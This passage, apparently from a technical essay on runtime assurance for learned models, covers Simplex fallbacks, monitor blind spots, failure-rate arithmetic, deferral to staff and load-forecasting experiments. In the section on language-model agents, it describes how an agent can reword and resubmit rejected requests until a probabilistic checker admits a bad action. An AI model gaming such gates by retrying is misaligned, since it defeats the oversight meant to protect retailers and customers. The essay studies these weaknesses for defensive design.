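By the 3/n rule, 90 days of shadow running without a serious miss rule out only miss rates above one every 30 days. Engineers also need to learn the right answer afterwards, which is easy for a load forecast. But a lender can't check whether the model was right to approve applicants whom the old rules rejected, because they never got a loan to repay. A refund agent running in shadow can't ask customers questions, so the log records only how each conversation would have started.

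Agreement between the model and the old code is weak evidence that their output is correct. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) point out that earlier experimenters had accepted any output on which two versions of a program agreed, and so could have missed errors common to both.

Hard limits use the model's output but cap the damage from its errors. Suppose a similar-day rule estimates demand at 9,000 megawatts and the code allows the model to depart from that by 5%, which gives a range of 8,550 to 9,450. If the model returns 8,000 and demand turns out to be 9,000, the limit cuts the shortfall from 1,000 megawatts to 450. The same limit can do harm on an exceptional day. If an ice storm drives demand to 10,500 megawatts and the model forecasts this correctly, the code lowers the forecast to 9,450. A utility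 that fears shortages more than idle plants could let the model raise the estimate freely but lower it only slightly.

Even when each decision is limited, the total across many decisions can be large. A refund agent with a cap of $100 per request and 10,000 requests a day could pay out $1 million in a day, so the retailer also needs a daily cap.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The architecture pairs a complex program that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

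*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. To use a faster, unverified program safely, they add code that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items, checks that the finished list is in order, and runs a timer. If the list is late or out of order, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The final list is correct however bad the fast program is, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

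This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. A controller's command often can't be checked this directly, so Simplex checks the state it would lead to. The monitor allows the command only if the simple controller could still recover from that state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can fly it stably.

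Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks. The first used a motor to keep a pendulum balanced upright. They calculated a set of states from which the simple backup controller is certain to restore the balance, called a region of attraction, and used its boundary to decide when to switch. The second was a small rover. They could not write equations that covered every hazard it might meet, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both systems the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network. A utility could use the same design for a learned controller that charges and discharges a battery to steady the voltage on a local line, with a fixed voltage rule as the backup.

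Engineers using this arrangement must verify everything that constrains the neural network, but not the network itself. Sha requires that the simple program always runs on time and works correctly despite faults in the complex one, and that those faults can't corrupt it. For this reason, Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions in isolated sections of one computer.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the learned controller can act only as freely as the certified region of its backup allows. If engineers can prove recovery from only a small set of states, the backup will take over often and the organisation will lose much of the model's benefit.

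### What monitors detect and what they miss

A monitor for a load forecaster has to check each forecast before anyone knows the actual demand, so it relies on indirect signs that the forecast may be wrong, whereas a pendulum's state can be measured directly.

| Sign | How the monitor uses it | Trouble it can catch | Trouble it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the inputs | Compares today's weather and calendar with the training data | A record heatwave | A lockdown in ordinary weather |
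| Ensemble disagreement | Runs several separately fitted models and measures how far their forecasts spread | Conditions on which the training data left the answer open | An error common to all the models |
| Recent error | Compares the past week's forecasts with actual demand | A lasting change in habits, after some days | The first day of any change |
| Physical limits | Compares values with what weather and equipment allow | A broken sensor or an impossible demand figure | A wrong but plausible value |

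Even a check against physical limits can miss a wrong reading if the value is physically possible. In the earlier example, where software reads a temperature of 30°C as 30°F, a check for impossible temperatures would miss this error because 30°F is an ordinary winter temperature. Comparing the reading with typical temperatures for the season or with the previous hour's reading would catch it.

Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have a deeper weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a distance monitor measures whether an input's learned features look unusual, not whether the input comes from a new distribution. They trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two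 alike. A common distance measure scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues also trained a detector directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. The detector still could not fully separate the two on the harder sets.

Monitors based on a model's uncertainty, including ensembles, raise false alarms on familiar but ambiguous inputs and can miss confident wrong answers on unfamiliar ones. For example, a decision tree returns the same figure for every temperature above the highest threshold it learned, so the trees in an ensemble may disagree no more at 45°C than at 38°C. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found that the intervals of tree-based methods stopped changing outside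 the training range. They also found that ensembles ranked their errors in the right order but understated their size.

Testing can't fully show how good a monitor is. Engineers can hold back some unfamiliar cases and count how many the monitor catches, but the National Academies committee points out that this assumes future surprises will resemble the held-back cases, which nobody can check before deployment.

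Using several monitors together catches more problems but also gives more false alarms. If each of the four monitors in the table gives a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others, the utility will have a false alarm on about 14 days a year.

### How often a monitored system fails

Let m be the share of decisions on which the model fails, d the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and f the share of the caught cases on which the fallback also fails. Then

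system failure rate = m × [(1 − d) + d × f]

With a model that fails 1 time in 1,000, a monitor that catches 95% of the failures and a fallback that fails 1 time in 200, this comes to

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.000055

The system fails about 5.5 times in 100,000 decisions, compared with 100 times for the model alone. About 5 of those 5.5 failures are errors that the monitor missed, so even a perfect fallback would only reduce the total to about 5.

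Now suppose that a distribution shift raises the model's failure rate to 1 in 20 and halves the monitor's detection rate to 47.5%. The system failure rate becomes

0.05 × (0.525 + 0.475 × 0.005) ≈ 0.026

or about 1 in 40. The model has become 50 times worse but the system about 480 times worse, because the share of errors that escape the monitor has also grown roughly tenfold. An organisation that tested the monitor only in normal conditions would not expect this.

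The formula leaves out false alarms, which add risk because this fallback fails five times as often as the model in normal conditions. If the monitor gives a false alarm on 2% of good decisions, and the fallback also fails on 1 in 200 of those, false alarms add about 10 failures per 100,000 decisions and nearly triple the total.

The detection rate is also the hardest of the three numbers to measure. A model that fails once in 1,000 decisions produces only about ten failures in 10,000 decisions to test the monitor on. A monitor that catches only 80% of failures would have an 11% chance of catching all ten.

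### Switching back and keeping the fallback ready

After a fallback takes over, someone must decide when the model may return. Using a single threshold for both switches can cause frequent switching. If a utility uses its fallback whenever the model's weekly error exceeds 3%, and the error hovers between 2.9% and 3.1%, the utility could switch between the two every few days. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and list dead zones, hysteresis and blending as ways to manage the change.

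Hysteresis means using different thresholds for leaving the model and returning to it. The utility might switch to the fallback at 4% and restore the model only after four weeks below 2.5%, running the model in shadow in the meantime. With blending, it would shift weight from one forecast to the other over several days. Some designs avoid switching by using a filter that adjusts each command just enough to keep it safe, but Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can introduce chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. If engineers refit the model while the fallback is in use, the model that returns is a new one with no track record.

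A fallback that rarely runs can become less reliable over time. If a daily forecaster fails on 1 day in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of the failures, the fallback replaces a bad forecast about once in three years. In that time, a data supplier may change a file format, or new rooftop solar panels may make the old temperature correction wrong. Staff who used to prepare forecasts by hand may have left. If the fallback's failure rate rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 as a result, the whole system's failure rate in normal conditions almost doubles, from 5.5 to about 9.8 days in 100,000.

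Nobody will notice that a fallback has decayed unless it runs. A utility can run the old rule every day beside the model and score both against actual demand, which costs little. To test the switch as well as the forecast, it can also put the rule, or the staff, in charge on a few planned days a year when an error would do little harm.

### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation above assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail when the model fails than at other times. Knight and Leveson's experiment is the classic evidence against such assumptions. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening object. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests before entering the experiment.

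In a million tests, six of the 27 programs never failed and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, ten times as many, and as many as eight failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some programmers, for example, tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and a shared classroom does not explain the result, because programs from both universities failed together.

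Knight and Leveson limited their finding to their application and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Later results are consistent with a partial benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that in a study of AI-written programs, a vote among three versions cut the mean number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining a set of infectious-disease forecasts would have brought a 97% improvement if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, but the actual improvement was 34%.

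A load forecaster and its fallback can also fail together because they share an input. Suppose a neural network and the similar-day rule that backs it up both take tomorrow's temperature from the same weather supplier, and the supplier's forecast is eight degrees too warm for a freezing morning. Both will predict too little demand. A monitor that compares their predictions will not raise an alarm because they agree, and the wrong temperature still looks plausible.

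Suppose one in five of the model's failures comes from the feed, and neither the monitor nor the fallback helps in those cases. The system failure rate is then

0.001 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05475) ≈ 0.00024

This is more than four times the earlier figure. Even a monitor that caught every other failure would lower it only to about 0.0002, because failures caused by the shared feed would remain.

Identical copies offer no protection against this kind of failure. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by every copy are the main common-cause concern and diversity of design is the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends diversity in the algorithms or sensors. The utility could add a second weather supplier, or use a fallback that needs no weather forecast, such as yesterday's demand plus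 a generous margin. That fallback would be less accurate on most days, but it would still work when the feed is wrong. Engineers should also check where each supplier gets its data, since two weather services may draw on the same public forecast.

### Abstaining and passing cases to staff

A model can also decline to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when to do so. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states it, the model should abstain when the expected cost of its decision exceeds the cost of rejecting the case. If a wrong refund decision costs a retailer $40 and a staff review costs $4, the model should send staff every request where its chance of error is above 10%.

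*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the model's probabilities contain errors. After a distribution shift, the model might estimate a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 20%. The rule could then have the model decide a case automatically at an average cost of $8, when review would cost $4. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a shift can make a model abstain too often or accept inputs unlike any in its training data.

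Researchers call this approach selective prediction. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts a well-known test in which Geifman and El-Yaniv let an image network abstain on ImageNet. The network answered on 60% of the images, leaving 40% that someone else would have to label. The right label was missing from its five best guesses on only 2% of the images it answered.

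At a service desk, the fallback is staff with limited time. Suppose a desk receives 10,000 contacts a day and the model passes 5% of them, or 500, to staff. If each case takes ten minutes, fifteen people who each spend six hours a day on these cases can handle 540, so the desk has a small margin. Then a faulty product or a policy change brings unfamiliar questions, and the share rises to 25%. The desk would need about 70 people to handle the resulting 2,500 cases a day.

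If the desk keeps its 15 people and its ten minutes per case, 1,960 cases go unanswered each day. After five days, 9,800 are waiting. Even if the share then returns to 5%, the staff can clear only 40 old cases a day, so clearing the backlog would take 245 working days. If the staff try to answer every case on the day it arrives, each one gets about two minutes instead of ten. Either way, the fallback performs much worse than its record from normal weeks suggests.

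Jumps of this size are plausible. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, only one of 12 methods could abstain, and it abstained on 85% of the cases furthest from its training data. At that rate, the desk would send 8,500 contacts a day to staff.

Engineers can make the rule for passing cases to staff depend on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves, for its model of a desk with limited capacity, that the penalty for passing on one more case rises as the queue grows, and that the best policy passes on a case only while the queue is below a threshold. This limits waiting times, but if the data shift, the model would decide more cases itself just when its answers are least reliable. Staff fatigue makes the choice harder. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) treats human service as perfect and constant, and proposes adding fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*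 (2026) builds changes in human performance into the rule.

A desk therefore needs a plan for a full queue as well as for an uncertain model. It might pay all claims below $20 automatically, tell other customers how long they will wait, and borrow trained staff from elsewhere. A grid control room has less freedom, because operators can't put demand in a queue.

### Language models that propose and code that executes

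In the lamp example from the first section, a language model can read the message and the photograph, then fill in a structured request with an order number, a reason and an amount. Written code, which an auditor can read, then looks up the delivery date, applies the returns policy and makes the payment.

The code must get its facts from the retailer's records. If the agent supplies the delivery date, the code is only checking the agent's claim. But some facts aren't in the records. The code can confirm that the lamp arrived 12 days ago and cost $60, but the language model has to judge from a photograph whether it arrived cracked. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes the same division for AI-proposed changes to cloud systems, where a gate enforces the approval procedure but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

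Many rules concern steps rather than facts. Examples in *PolicyGuard* (2026) include verifying a customer's identity before a refund and getting explicit confirmation before a booking. A check that receives only the final command can't detect whether the agent did either. *PolicyGuard* uses a second language model to read the whole conversation before each action, while *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into fixed checks. In tests reported in *NOMOS*, a rebuilt version of *PolicyGuard* lengthened simulations by 74% on average, while a fixed check took microseconds. A retailer can also make a step checkable by having the identity service record each verification and the refund code require that record.

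Blocking an action doesn't show the agent what it left out. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore turns the policy into a map of required steps and tells the agent which one comes next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that fixed enforcement preserved task success and improved compliance in simulated airline and retail service.

A language model that checks another can make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

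Retries cause a further problem. An agent whose request fails can reword it and submit it again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate what this does to a check that wrongly admits a bad action with probability α. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k bad attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5%, this probability is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. Fixed code that reads the same records gives the same answer however the request is worded, so the remaining risk is in the records.

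Wan and colleagues also prove when such a gate makes the choice of model irrelevant to safety. It must define a set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe one, leave the model no way around it, and have a certified fallback behind it. The retailer could then replace the language model with a newer version without repeating the safety argument. The guarantee has a limit, which they express as

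α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action in one situation, β is the chance of failing to permit a useful one in another, and δ measures how different the gate's inputs are in the two situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely distinct). If an honest and a dishonest customer send the same words and photograph, δ is zero. A gate that pays 95% of such honest claims must also pay at least 95% of the false ones, whatever its design.

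Correct code can also allow the wrong outcome. If a customer wants a replacement lamp and the agent requests a refund, the refund may pass every check. Errors can also arise in translating the policy, because a phrase such as "normal wear" has no obvious equivalent in code, so engineers must check the compiled rules against the original text.

### Minimising trust in AI, and tasks with no simple checker

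*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a general case for designs of this kind. It starts from the earlier result that software that has run for n hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another n hours without one. If engineers are also 95% confident from studying the design that the software has no faults, it is likely to run another 10n hours without a failure. Nobody understands the inside of a neural network well enough to have that confidence, so its test record can't justify the longer prediction.

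They conclude that the guarantee should come from simpler components that surround the model and that engineers can understand and verify. They welcome efforts to make the model itself trustworthy through training and built-in guardrails, and expect real systems to combine both approaches, but they give those efforts little weight in a safety argument.

Nuclear plants are one of their examples. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The other two keep shutdowns rare, because shutdowns are expensive. The same reasoning supports putting a learned monitor in front of a crude, verified backup. The monitor does not have to be perfect if its job is only to reduce the number of abrupt interventions.

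The main objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby raise themselves, is that a simple guard may not exist. A drone that must stay inside a block of airspace is easy to guard, because ordinary navigation equipment can locate it. A guard for a self-driving car needs to know where the pedestrians are, and usually gets this from machine learning. Before a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's software kept reclassifying the victim as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle" and never worked out a path for her. A perfectly verified braking rule would also have failed if it had relied on the same information. Guards without machine learning avoid this dependence, but they tend to brake late, hard and too often.

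Human reviewers don't solve the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

Forecasts are harder still to check, because the utility must act before the correct answer exists. A checker that could reliably reject a forecast for being 4% too low would have to predict demand to within 4%. If a simple formula could do that, the utility would hardly need the learned model. Code can verify that a schedule of power plants meets the forecast with the required reserve, but not that the forecast is right. The same limit applies to lending. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a checker could test a loan decision against policy using explanations such as "approved if your income were $5,000 higher". This can reveal a breach of policy, although a system can produce misleading explanations. It can't determine whether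 the applicant will repay.

Where no checker exists, they propose changing the task until one does. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, a utility can limit the harm a bad forecast can do instead of verifying each forecast, for instance by holding more reserve and keeping some fast-starting plants available. Ordinary code can check that both are in place. At an assumed $5 per megawatt for each hour, an extra 1,000 megawatts of reserve all year costs about $44 million, which the utility can compare with the model's benefits. A lender can cap the total value of loans that a new model approves until enough of them have been repaid or have defaulted. This limits the lender's losses but doesn't help applicants whom the model wrongly turns down.

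## Experiments on forecasting, grid and credit models under changed conditions

The failure rates in the previous section's examples were assumptions. Researchers can measure some of them by running several models on the same data from a period when conditions changed and comparing their errors. Such an experiment can show which models performed best under that change, but not how often such changes occur or how the same models would perform under a different one.

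The lockdowns of spring 2020 gave researchers a sharp change in electricity demand to study. Spain and Italy used over 20% less electricity than usual, according to *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022).

### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude fitted models to French demand from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested them on the months that followed. All three worked for EDF, the main French electricity provider, which uses generalised additive models as its main forecasting tool. They started with a model of this type, which adds up separate curves for the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand a day and a week earlier. In France such models are usually wrong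 by about 1% of demand on average. In the first weeks of the lockdown the error was about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

The researchers built an adaptive version that keeps the curves but gives each one a multiplier, which changes after every error. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as data arrive. With a single multiplier, the forecast for the next similar day is

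new forecast = old forecast + K × (actual demand − old forecast)

K = Pf² / (Pf² + σ²)

Here f is the forecast before the multiplier, P is the uncertainty about the multiplier, and σ² is the variance of ordinary forecast errors. Suppose the model forecasts 60,000 megawatts and demand is 54,000. The next forecast is 59,700 if K is 0.05 and 57,000 if K is 0.5. A high K makes the forecast adjust faster to a real change, but in normal weeks it also makes the forecast react to random variation. One version therefore raised P sharply only on the day the lockdown started.

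| Average error, % of demand | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Adaptive model | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Adaptive model, given the lockdown date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Past demand only | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted mix without the Saturday rule | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
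| Weighted mix with the Saturday rule | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Adapting the model removed about a quarter of the fixed model's error in the first month, and giving it the lockdown date removed about a quarter of the remaining error. A person had to supply that date because the model could not have found it in its own data on the first morning.

The Saturday rule is a crude adjustment based on human knowledge. Demand on lockdown weekdays had begun to look like Saturday demand, so the researchers ran the ordinary model as if every day were a Saturday. The rule alone did worse than the fixed model. But its forecasts were too low while the other models' were too high, so including it cut the mix's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) likewise proposes using earlier weekends to imitate New York's demand under the stay-at-home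 order.

Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also tried adjusting the French model by the change in Italian demand. On the first two days this gave a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the adaptive model with the lockdown date. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted forecasts were off by 6.09% on average, almost twice the error of the fixed model. An emergency correction needs an end date, or at least someone who checks whether it still helps.

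### A forecasting contest a year into the pandemic

The IEEE, an engineering association, sponsored a contest to forecast electricity demand in an undisclosed city. Teams forecast the next day's hourly demand for 30 days, from 18 January to 16 February 2021, and received the actual figures after each submission. Farrokhabadi and colleagues, who organised the contest, compared every entry with a simple rule that copied demand from the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday).

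Of the twenty teams that finished, only nine beat the rule by more than chance would explain. Ten did worse than the rule, one of them with four times its error. The leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* gives an average error of 10.8 megawatts for the winners and 15.5 for the rule, in a city that used about 1,100 megawatts on average.

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) also gives results for the separate models used to build the winning entry. The fixed versions were trained on data up to 1 January 2020. All versions in the table include a correction based on the latest hourly errors.

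| Average error, megawatts | Fixed, early 2020 before the lockdowns | Fixed, contest period | Adaptive, contest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.5 |
| Generalised additive model | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.7 |
| Small neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The model that used only past demand was the worst of the four before the lockdowns, but a year later it was the best of the fixed models and the only one that beat the copying rule. A utility that had chosen its fallback by accuracy in normal months would have rejected the fixed model that was most accurate a year later. This finding may not generalise, because in the French results a model based only on past demand did worse than the fixed model throughout.

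Adaptation halved the linear regression's error. Retraining was less effective. A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) refitted every day on all the available data still had an error of 15.0, barely better than copying, likely because three years of older data outweighed the recent months.

De Vilmarest and Goude kept adjusting their method during the contest. On one day they relied entirely on the model that had done best the week before. They later calculated that their average error would have been 10.51 megawatts instead of 10.84 if they had left the first version alone. One month in one city is little evidence, but it fits the French results. Human intervention helped when people knew something not yet in the data, such as the date of a lockdown, but not when they were reacting to the same recent errors that the software was already using.

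By the time of the contest, teams had months of pandemic data to learn from, so Farrokhabadi and colleagues doubt that the results show how the methods would handle another kind of disruption. They also note that large collections of models are expensive to maintain.

### Newer load forecasters

Recent time-series foundation models learn general patterns from large collections of data from many fields, so they can forecast a utility's data without first training on its history. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) describes two of them. TimesFM was trained on 100 billion data points. Chronos converts numbers into tokens and predicts the next token, as a language model does with text.

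*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compared four foundation models with four models trained specifically for load forecasting. Chronos-2 was the most accurate overall, both with and without further training on load data. When inputs such as weather forecasts became very unreliable, TimesNet, one of the specifically trained models, was more robust. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) shows that the size of Chronos models' gains also depends on the seasonal reference they are compared with.

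*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) also tested foundation models, among other models. Its error measure compares each model with a simple forecast that repeats past demand, and lower scores are better. The main ensemble scored about 0.48 on days above 35°C and 0.84 on days below 15°C. When households abruptly turned on their heaters, every model missed the jump in demand, including those that had the recorded temperature as an input. The rule that repeats past demand did worst a week later, when the weather warmed and consumption fell again, because it was still copying the cold week.

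Heat alone raises forecast errors less in some systems. In California, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) found that average errors were only 3.4% higher above 30°C. In Texas, the effect depended on the model. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports errors for 2024–2025 as a whole and for 142 extreme events within that period. A recurrent neural network's error nearly doubled, from 2.20% overall to 4.30% in the extreme events, while a transformer's fell from 1.41% to 1.30%. Both models used weather data, and their overall errors alone would not have revealed this difference.

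### How weather errors enter load forecasts

Obst and colleagues gave their models recorded temperatures, but a control room has only forecasts. Their results therefore leave out the error that a wrong weather forecast would add. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) estimates that an error of 1°C can throw a load forecast off by hundreds of megawatts. In the contest data, the supplied temperature forecasts were wrong by 3.0°C on average in 2020. Repeating the temperature from a day or two earlier would have given a smaller average error of 2.1°C. De Vilmarest and Goude used a statistical correction to reduce the error to 1.7°C.

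Using more than one weather supplier helps somewhat. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, ran one French load model on three different weather forecasts. Its typical day-ahead error in 2024 was between 1,000 and 1,072 megawatts with a single weather forecast, and 957 megawatts when they averaged the three resulting load forecasts. Disagreement among the three was also a useful warning sign. Combining the forecasts improved the estimate of the 99th percentile of demand by 11% over a model with a single weather source, and by 17% when the combination also used that disagreement.

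Small errors in forecast wind speed can cause larger errors in predicted wind farm output. Below a turbine's full-power speed, output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too low leads to a power forecast about 27% too low. In a violent storm, underestimating the wind can instead lead to overestimating power, because turbines shut down to prevent damage. An operator who expected merely strong wind would plan for high output when the turbines were producing none.

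### AI weather models on record-breaking days

AI weather models now often beat physics-based ones on average. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI models on conditions outside their training data. The test cases were all the temperatures and wind speeds in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for heat, cold or wind at the same point on a global grid in the same calendar month. They included 162,751 heat records.

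The physics-based comparison was HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. Over 2020 as a whole, GraphCast and Fuxi, two of the three main AI models, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. In record-breaking cases, HRES almost always beat all three. The AI models underestimated how extreme both hot and cold records were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to fail on the same events, so buying forecasts from two AI models protects a utility less than it might seem.

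Later work disputes what this result means. An AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 36°C and a 10% chance of 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 36.6°C, so the model never forecasts a record, even if it has learned the probabilities exactly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes the record. Comparing forecasts only on days when records fell favours HRES, because its false alarms on other days aren't counted.

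In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of the earlier study, counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. Each cell below gives the share of actual records that the model missed, followed by the share of its record forecasts that were false alarms.

| Model | Heat records | Cold records | Wind records |
|---|---|---|---|
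| HRES (physics-based) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |

For every 1,000 actual heat records, HRES missed 469 and gave 990 false alarms, while Aurora missed 732 and gave 112. HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A grid operator that pays for a few idle plants after a false alarm but risks blackouts after a miss would probably prefer HRES on these figures.

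Newer AI models avoid part of the problem by producing an ensemble, which is a set of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

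Those figures come from comparisons with ECMWF's estimate of the weather at each grid point. When Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI models still did better, but about half of the record highs were hotter than every forecast in their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for temperature in four AI ensembles, but less consistent results for wind. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 20.8% better than the physics ensemble on heat records, but about 99% of that gain came from cases in which no record was broken. When a record was broken, its forecasts were 3.1% worse. For extreme cold, all four AI models outperformed the physics ensemble on the events themselves. The most extreme thresholds had few cases, only 28 for heat.

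These results strongly suggest that AI weather models can predict beyond past records, but they don't show that a single AI forecast is a safe input to a load model on a record-breaking day. *Turning Up the Heat* (Ennis, 2025) found that GraphCast was more accurate than a physics-based ensemble in most places across 60 US heat waves, but still forecast temperatures that were too low before and during them. A load model given those temperatures will tend to predict too little demand for air conditioning. A utility can reduce this risk by running its load model on every member of a weather ensemble and setting its reserve from the spread of the results.

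### Neural networks that choose the dispatch

Once an operator has a demand forecast, it must decide how much each plant should produce. The optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest dispatch that stays within the grid's limits. Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts. A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it can carry only 600 megawatts. A plant in the city charges $50. The cheapest dispatch takes 600 megawatts from the distant plant and 400 from the city plant, and costs $32,000 an hour.

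On a real grid the calculation covers many plants and lines, and operators repeat it throughout the day. A neural network fitted to solved examples can produce an answer much faster than a conventional solver. But the solver enforces the limits, while the network only approximates the solver's answers. In the example, the network might return 606 and 392 megawatts. Both figures are within 2% of the right answer, but the line is overloaded by 6 megawatts and the city is 2 megawatts short. The cheapest dispatch often uses a line or plant right up to its limit, so even a small error can exceed it.

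Average error is therefore a poor measure of safety here. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest violation of grid limits that a trained neural network could produce within a defined range of inputs. They expressed the neural network and the grid limits as one optimisation problem and used a solver to find the worst case. On test grids with up to 300 connection points, the guaranteed worst case was up to ten times as large as the worst violation found by conventional testing.

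The worst cases were at the edges of the training range, which random tests rarely sample. If a tester varies demand at 20 substations independently and uniformly, the chance that all 20 fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 10⁻²⁰, but a heat wave can raise demand that high at all of them on the same afternoon. Venzke and colleagues made the worst case less severe by training the neural network on a wider range than it would operate in.

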